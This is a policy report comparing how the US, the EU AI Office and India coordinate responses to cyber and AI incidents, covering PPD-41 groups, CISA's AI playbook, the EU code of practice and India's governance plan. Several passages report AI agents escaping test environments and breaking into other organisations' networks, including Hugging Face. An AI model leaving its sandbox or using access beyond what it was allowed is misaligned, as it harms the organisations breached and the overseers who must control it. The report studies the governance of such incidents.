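| Attacker, according to the US government | Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service | Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security |
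| CISA's first emergency directive | 13 December 2020 | 3 March 2021 |
| Start of the coordination group | Announced 16 December 2020 | First met 16 March 2021 |
| End of the group | By 19 April 2021 | By 19 April 2021 |
| Federal members | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, with support from the National Security Agency | The same |
| Private companies | Took part, but not as formal partners | About 10 as formal partners |
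| Review afterwards | 60-day review by the NSC | No formal review |

CISA acted before either group existed. It ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down affected machines three days before the SolarWinds group formed, and it issued its Exchange order 13 days before that group's first meeting. Neither order applied to private companies, though they could ask CISA for technical help. The government needed a court's permission to act on victims' machines, so on 9 April 2021 the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove the Exchange attackers' remote-access scripts from servers in the United States.

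The Exchange group brought in companies as formal partners because they had information the government lacked. The companies helped officials see the full extent of the incident, track patching and identify obstacles. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) said that both groups were standing down because patching had vastly increased and the number of victims had fallen. It listed including private partners "at the executive and tactical levels" among the lessons for future incidents. However, ten partners could not represent 400,000 customers, and most affected parties had to rely on published advisories.

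Officials from three of the four agencies told GAO that working with companies had made the response more efficient. Three also credited the regular meetings, which were daily at first and later a few times a week. These are the opinions of people who ran the response, and GAO did not test what would have happened without a group. Still, all 23 civilian agencies GAO surveyed had patched or disconnected their affected Exchange servers.

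Information moved more slowly than one might expect from the meetings. Law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies followed different secrecy rules, and officials complained that email was their only shared channel. One official wanted to replace the manual system with an automated one.

Some of the evidence was missing, and a coordination group could not recover it by sharing records faster. Some agencies kept network logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the SolarWinds intruders had been inside for months. Six of the 23 civilian agencies reported that they lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their own after-action reports, eight blamed gaps in logs for slowing their response.

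The groups also dissolved well before the work was finished. CISA gave agencies until 16 July 2021, or 90 days from discovery, to remove the SolarWinds intruders if they had gone further than the initial breach. An executive order of May 2021 set out longer-term measures, which covered log-keeping, contract terms that had stopped technology suppliers from sharing information, and a new board to investigate major incidents.

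The government did not follow the annex in reviewing either incident. The SolarWinds review took 60 days, twice the time allowed for the report, and its full text remained restricted. Officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of the Exchange incident, in which the government first tried to make companies full partners in a group.

### The AI playbook and the planned sharing centre

In August 2021 CISA announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a standing partnership in which federal agencies, companies and state and local governments plan for attacks. It gives companies a government contact before an emergency, which the Exchange partners' coordination group had not done.

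JCDC began its AI work with two tabletop exercises, in June and September 2024, in which participants talked through how they would respond to an imagined incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies, federal agencies and international partners took part. They considered more than conventional cyber attacks, to find out what information people would need to share, how officials and companies should communicate, and where they could work together.

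CISA used the results to write the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing cybersecurity information. A company that discovers an attack on its AI system can report what happened, how it noticed, which model or product was affected and what technical traces the attacker left. It can also report suspicious activity before any damage occurs. A colour label from the Traffic Light Protocol shows recipients how widely they may share the information.

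CISA can then check the report against its other information, warn organisations that may be exposed, help coordinate a fix and publish an advisory. Companies decide whether to report and how much to include. The playbook sets no deadline and no penalty for staying silent, though duties to report under other laws still apply. Developers have a good reason to use the playbook if they want help against a thief, but they can ignore it if they fear embarrassment.

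The Trump administration planned a separate information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs let organisations in the same field exchange warnings about threats, and banks, hospitals and technology companies already have their own. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the work of setting up the AI-ISAC to the White House cyber director's office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

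*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres rather than a new one. Members of existing centres already know one another, and a new centre would have to build that trust from nothing. But existing centres are mostly organised by industry, while a flaw in a widely used model could affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day. If these centres take on AI, someone will still have to pass warnings between them.

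### Legal protection for sharing

A company that tells others about an attack may give customers or investors grounds to sue. Rivals that exchange information also risk breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Two competing AI developers could, for instance, compare the network addresses that a group of thieves had used against both, but the law would not protect them if they compared prices.

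Congress passed the law for ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Short extensions in government funding bills have renewed it since, but it had lapsed twice by November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A long-term renewal has bipartisan support. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants the renewal to ban government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed renewing the law through fiscal year 2035. One of his two bills would also retroactively protect companies that shared information during a lapse.

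The House included a renewal of the 2015 cyber information-sharing law through 2035 in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the renewal. The provision would add a definition of AI to the law and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. The law's latest extension and government funding both expire on 11 December 2026. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that would include funding and possibly the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing funding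 that would last until late March. Either the defence bill or the funding measure could extend the 2015 law, but Congress had passed neither by early December.

The uncertainty has done less damage so far than the law's supporters might have feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among those already sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. If so, AI companies may be more affected, because many have less experience of sharing than banks or established security firms.

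### CISA's reduced means

Companies also lost a protected forum in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let them discuss weaknesses with officials in private. Its successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA created it to expand information sharing and coordination.

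ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that the old council gave its participants, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly. The 2015 law fills only part of the gap because it covers specific signs of a threat, and a frank discussion of how an industry might fail goes well beyond those.

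An executive order of May 2021 called for a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, beginning with SolarWinds. The order set no deadline for the board to start, and the board still did not exist in December 2021. When it began work in 2022, it examined a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead of SolarWinds. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

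In November 2026, House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a body that would find the causes of major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more. It could not regulate anyone, so companies would be free to ignore its advice. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings, which might make witnesses more open. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation.

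CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts because it had fewer people and less money. Another of the November bills would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies. Without such specialists, CISA could have to deal with an AI agent that its staff do not understand, as the Coast Guard did with the well, and it would lack the authority that the Coast Guard had.

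### When the AI system causes the harm

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker. If an AI agent enters another company's network without permission, as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's in July 2026, the event fits the definition, and the three lead agencies can take their usual roles. The directive would not apply if a model helped someone plan a physical attack without compromising the security of any computer.

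Roles are harder to assign when an AI developer's own agent breaks into someone else's network. SolarWinds, whose software spread the harm to its customers, was also a victim and could help investigators look for an outside attacker, but in the developer's case there may not be one. CISA would want the developer's engineers in the coordination group because they have the logs and may be able to shut the agent down. The FBI might want to question the same engineers about a possible crime, and their lawyers would then have reason to advise silence. Having separate leads for help and investigation gives the developer a less threatening agency to call. But the two leads have to share information, so the developer could not assume that CISA would keep what it said from the FBI.

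PPD-41's rule on telling others creates a bigger problem because it defers to "affected entities" without defining them. If officials counted the developer as one, the company that caused the harm could influence when its victims heard about it. The directive's wording allows officials to avoid this by deferring only to the organisations whose systems the agent had entered, but they will lose time if they have to settle the point during an incident.

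The 2015 law has a similar gap. A developer could probably share technical traces that help others recognise its agent. Other developers would also want to know what instructions the agent had, how it behaved in testing and whether other versions might do the same, but the law's protection for this information is less clear. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. In those attacks, the AI system is still the target.

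PPD-41 also doesn't give any of its leads the power to make a developer stop running a model. The directive assigns no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the contact point for developers under incident practices of October 2026. A coordination group could invite the Center and the developer to join, as the Exchange group invited its private partners, but the developer could refuse.

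## The European AI Office and the code of practice for general-purpose models

The European AI Office at first had little more power over AI developers than an American cyber coordination group has. In September 2024 it convened developers, researchers and campaign groups to write a voluntary code of practice, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the underlying law. Within weeks it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, how they kept their models secure.

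### The AI Office and the bodies around it

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission decides on fines. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these providers must test their models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber attack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

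Three other bodies advise the Office but cannot give orders to companies. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, which helps coordinate how countries apply the Act. An advisory forum includes members from industry, academia and civil society. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement and can alert the Office to a model it considers a systemic risk.

National authorities have their own powers, mainly over finished products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for products whose maker also provides the underlying model, and for those built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office therefore handles a chatbot from OpenAI, while a national authority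 handles a bank's chatbot built on the same OpenAI model. The Commission acknowledges that this will work only if member states name their authorities and give them enough money and staff.

### Drafting the code

The AI Act set out model providers' duties in general terms and required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that would spell out those duties in detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until formal European standards exist. The Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening plenary on 30 September, by the European Audiovisual Observatory's count, and a public consultation drew nearly 430 submissions.

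The participants divided into four working groups. *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Werner, 2024) lists their subjects as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risk, and risk management inside companies. The AI Office chose independent experts as the groups' chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the drafts. According to the European Commission, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks.

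Model providers also had their own workshops. One took place before the first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, theinternetofthings.eu's repost of the Commission's announcement. The four working groups discussed that draft over four days the following week, and the plenary met on the fifth day. Provider workshops continued through the later rounds.

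The European Commission published the second draft in December, with an opening statement in which the chairs wrote that they had little time after receiving comments and had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding detail. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond. A third draft came out in March, with comments due by 30 March. The organisers had planned to finish in April, but the final code appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the first legal duties on general-purpose models took effect.

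The AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses in its closing message to participants, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC posted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That is little more than one response per stakeholder across three drafts. Provan and Kenis would not expect a group this large to govern itself, and it did not. Participants never voted on the text. The chairs settled the wording, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Companies could still decide whether to sign, and a code that the leading developers rejected would have been of little use, so the chairs had reason to listen to them.

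The result has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the safety chapter with Chinese and American rules. It singles out four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
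- loss of human control over an AI system
- sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a framework that sorts models into risk tiers by what they can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when its models might go beyond the highest tier already reached. This gives the authorities some time to prepare. The company also commits to lighter checks at set points in a model's life, such as when the computing power used in training passes a certain amount.

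### Reporting a serious incident

The code of practice makes the law's incident reporting rule more specific. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A company could dispute for weeks what counts as undue delay. The final code instead sets a fixed number of days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

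| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code allows five times as long to report a death as a power cut, perhaps because infrastructure failures and cyber attacks can spread while officials wait, whereas linking a death to an AI model may take some investigation. American state laws are stricter on this point. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents, as Zhang and colleagues note.

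The first report can be brief. While an incident continues, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report early. Companies submit reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, as instructed in the European Commission's *Guidelines for GPAI providers*.

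The reporting rules still have two weaknesses. The deadline is counted from when a company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. The code also requires companies to report to public authorities but not to warn the organisation that the model harmed.

### Signatures and complaints

Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it meets the Act's requirements. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, though both groups have the same legal duties.

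Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it objected especially to the copyright rules. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

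Civil-society groups had the opposite complaint. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, argued that model providers had privileged access to the chairs and had used it to weaken the code. The Commission's announcements confirm that providers had separate workshops. According to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, other participants could speak in working-group meetings, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls. But few people can speak for long in a meeting of hundreds, and the organisers choose the poll questions.

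The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". The Commission described the drafts as reflecting the views of both the working groups and the provider workshops. Neither statement explains how the chairs weighed a comment from a provider against one from a charity. The Act accounts for some of the imbalance, since it lets the Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other industries may "support the process". There was also a practical reason to meet providers separately, since only they knew whether their engineers could do what a draft asked. That would justify consulting them on technical questions, but not giving them a greater say over how much risk the public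 should accept.

Much of industry thought the whole law was moving too fast. In early July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule that August, as ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* reports. Mistral signed the code anyway. The EU later postponed other parts of the Act.

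### Powers and first requests

The AI Office could not enforce the new duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its main powers are to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

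The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about 10 letters on safety had gone to companies with the most advanced models, and about 20 on copyright and training data had gone to others. She told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*; dpa, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI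 und Anthropic*, 2026).

The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. It had already held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

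The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and lawyers and reporters differ on how much force they had. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

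People outside the AI Office can also prompt an inquiry. The Office has opened one channel for complaints about the AI products it supervises and another for whistleblowers at AI companies. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about the model's provider. A company that an AI agent has broken into may not be a customer of the agent's developer, in which case it does not have that right.

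The Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few. A legal power to test models also doesn't guarantee quick access to them. AFP reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export-control orders.

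### Agents that escaped from tests

The first serious dispute concerns control incidents that began before the Office had its new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI notified European authorities of the break-in. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the Commission asked both developers about such incidents in October, and on 6 November it sent them more specific questions.

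In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A shorter reporting deadline would not help with incidents that a company has not noticed.

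It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties generally apply to models on the market, with exemptions for research and testing before release. Legal experts therefore doubt that it covers a model still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In the same article, a Commission official replies that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during development, and they regret that the EU shelved a separate law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

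Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one its developer has never released, and a court may have to decide where the duty begins.

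According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on 24 November, more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By early December it had not announced a breach or a fine. Even with directive power, the Office has so far worked at the pace of an investigation, so someone else would have to lead during the first days of an emergency.

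### What the prospect of enforcement changed

The leading developers knew that the duties would bind them whether or not they signed the code, and that a regulator would later judge them against it or something like it. This gave them a reason to help write the code, and probably explains why so many took part and why most of the best-known ones signed. CISA could not offer developers the same reason to help with its voluntary AI playbook.

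Signatures alone are weak evidence of the law's influence, though. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance, which suggests that developers will also sign promises that carry no fines, at least when the state supports them. Meta refused to sign the European code even though it faced the same law as OpenAI.

How companies behaved after signing is more informative, and their record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On copyright, a year after the duties began, the Office wrote to providers that had not published summaries of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The threat of a future fine had not made these companies act.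 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the rules have since forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details.

The prospect of enforcement also had a drawback during drafting. A sentence in the code could help decide a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, so companies had good reason to fight over the wording, and the provider workshops gave them a place to do so. On balance, the Office's future enforcement powers seem to have done more to get developers to take part than to make them open with the Office.

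The Office still needs both roles. It rewards cooperation, and Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. It also chairs a taskforce in which the code's signatories discuss how to apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic are entitled to take part, even though the Office may soon open proceedings against them. If it does, their lawyers will probably advise them to say less in those meetings, and other signatories may also say less.

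## India's AI Governance Group and its three-stage action plan

India has no equivalent of the AI Act that the European AI Office enforces, and by early December 2026 it still had no general AI law. It started with a plan for a coordinating group, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote the plan for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The plan groups 20 tasks into short, medium and long term. MeitY created the group in April 2026, but with a different chair and without any of the regulators the committee had wanted on it.

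### Who coordinates, advises and enforces

The committee wanted to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) would therefore still oversee a bank's lending model, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) would still oversee a telephone company's AI customer-service agent. These regulators would keep their powers to write rules, handle complaints and enforce the law in their own fields.

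An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy among the regulators and ministries, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines. The committee wanted a small, permanent body that could make decisions, but it did not propose letting the group fine companies or overrule regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and diplomacy. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and give technical advice. MeitY would keep the main responsibility for AI within the government, both promoting the technology and giving guidance on its regulation.

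The fastest reporting duty in this arrangement predates the plan. Since 2022, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. The European code of practice allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The six-hour rule would probably apply if an AI agent broke into a company's network in India, but it would not apply to an AI system that wrongly refused people loans.

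MeitY set up the group on 13 April 2026, about five months after it released the Guidelines, and named it the AI Governance and Economic Group. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, it is India's first formal inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) and *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) list the members of the group and the expert committee, and both memberships differ from the plan.

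| | Proposed in November 2025 | Set up in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the group | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and IT, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | Electronics and IT, Science and Technology, Telecommunications, Economic Affairs |
| Regulators and sector bodies | Seven named, including RBI, TRAI and the Data Protection Board | None |
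| Other members | NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, National Security Council Secretariat |
| Expert committee | Specialists in AI research, engineering, law, public administration and national security | MeitY's secretary as chair, two academics, three industry bodies |

MeitY holds three of the group's ten seats, filled by the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw; his junior minister, Jitin Prasada; and the ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan. Krishnan convenes the group and also chairs the expert committee that advises it. The two academics on the committee are Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists the industry bodies as Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association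 for Information Technology. The committee cannot make decisions. Its job is to inform the group, as News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) explains.

A group of ten can decide more quickly than one with a seat for every regulator. But the regulators have the enforcement powers, and the group now has to coordinate them without having them as members. For example, the telecommunications department has a seat, but TRAI, the telecom regulator, does not.

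The group must also do work the committee did not propose. It must plan the use of AI over the next decade, estimate which jobs and regions AI will affect, and sort possible uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". These tasks came from the government's Economic Survey, which had called for an authority to align AI with the needs of the labour market, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*.

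### Twenty tasks without dates

The committee did not assign tasks to specific bodies in the action plan, so the right-hand column of this table is based on the roles it gave each body elsewhere in the Guidelines.

| Stage | Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Set up the Governance Group | None named |
| Short | Set up the expert committee | MeitY |
| Short | Develop an Indian system for classifying AI risks | None named |
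| Short | Find gaps in the law and suggest amendments | Governance Group |
| Short | Adopt voluntary safety frameworks | Companies that develop or deploy AI |
| Short | Publish a circular listing the rules that apply | AI Safety Institute, as one option |
| Short | Prepare the incident database and complaint channels | Companies that deploy AI, for complaints only |
| Short | Develop rules on who is liable for harm | None named |
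| Short | Widen access to data, computing power and models | IndiaAI Mission, ministries, regulators and states |
| Short | Train the public and regulators | AI Safety Institute, on safety |
| Short | Bring tools such as deepfake detection into use | AI Safety Institute |
| Medium | Publish common standards | Bureau of Indian Standards, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Medium | Run the national incident database | None named |
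| Medium | Amend laws where necessary | None named |
| Medium | Try out risky uses under supervision, with some legal immunity | None named |
| Medium | Connect AI to public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity system | None named |
| Long | Review the plan and the rules | None named |
| Long | Adopt new laws for new risks | None named |
| Long | Expand diplomacy on AI | Ministry of External Affairs |
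| Long | Study possible future risks | AI Safety Institute |

Nine tasks have no named owner. None has a date, so nobody can fairly call most of the plan late. The nearest thing to a deadline in the Guidelines is a suggestion that MeitY may publish a schedule for complying with voluntary measures "in the next 9-12 months". It is unclear whether the schedule or the compliance would be due by then.

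India's first, "short-term" stage also differs from the first hours of an oil spill. It consists of building institutions and writing rules, and includes no emergency procedure. To address the loss of control over AI systems, the committee recommended human review at critical decision points and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene. Companies would build in these safeguards beforehand, but the recommendations do not specify who would lead if the safeguards failed.

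### The incident database

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents because India lacked its own evidence of the harm AI was causing. This evidence was meant to shape India's system for classifying risks. But the classification is a short-term task and the database would not start running until the medium term, so the first version of the classification would be made without the database's evidence.

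The short-term work is mostly preparation. Local databases can feed a national one only if they all record incidents in the same format. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has already published a draft format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

Incident reporting would begin in the medium term. Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could submit reports. Regulators or other authorised bodies would keep the local databases, and the national system would search across them. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

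Suppose an insurer finds that its AI tool has been rejecting valid claims. It could report the fault to a database kept by the insurance regulator, and the national system might then reveal similar faults at banks. Customers who want their money would have to use the insurer's own complaints process, which the committee wanted to keep separate from the database. The committee proposed no duty to warn other customers whose claims the tool might have rejected.

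It is less clear who would analyse the reports. The committee suggested that law-enforcement agencies work with the AI Safety Institute and the expert committee to use the reports to assess risks to sensitive sectors, such as power grids. It also wanted the database to include classified intelligence on cyberattacks and disinformation. Both ideas could make companies more reluctant to report, because a promise of no penalties is less reassuring if the police can read their reports.

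In the long term, the reports could lead to stricter rules. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, and it wanted new laws to address emerging risks. But voluntary reports are a poor guide to where those risks are, because a company that reports twenty incidents may just be more honest than one that reports none.

On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines for a compulsory AI incident system for telecoms. Companies would record incidents at four levels of severity, including those that occur during testing, and report critical and high-severity ones to the regulator. They would also be responsible for AI that they buy from other firms. The draft requires companies to resolve customers' reports of harm within a "reasonable time" but does not define it, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports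 of AI Harm* (2026). Comments were open until 4 December. It is unclear whether anyone had started work on the national database by then.

### What India had carried out by December 2026

The most visible progress was in computing power and training. The government offered about 38,000 graphics processors to researchers and start-ups in August 2025 and more than 45,000 by June 2026. It had also approved 543 data and AI laboratories in smaller cities, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), an opinion article on the plan's first year. In August 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of training 10 million young people in AI skills within a year. Some of these programmes began before the Guidelines, so not all of this progress resulted from the plan.

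Regulators and ministries also made rules. In February 2026 MeitY gave online platforms new duties concerning deepfakes and other synthetic content. The securities regulator extended its rules on retail algorithmic trading to all stockbrokers in April, and in June the RBI published draft guidelines on the risks of financial models. New consumer rules on misleading search results and algorithmic rankings will take effect in January 2027.

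The Governance Group's influence is hard to find in this list. MeitY issued the deepfake rules two months before the group existed, and the financial regulators were already working on AI before the committee published its plan. It is also unclear how often, if ever, the group has met. Soon after the group was created, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that it would argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including the developers of large language models. Business Standard added that the group planned to direct money to selected uses in health care, agriculture and education, with results expected in 12 to 18 months, so the first would be due in 2027.

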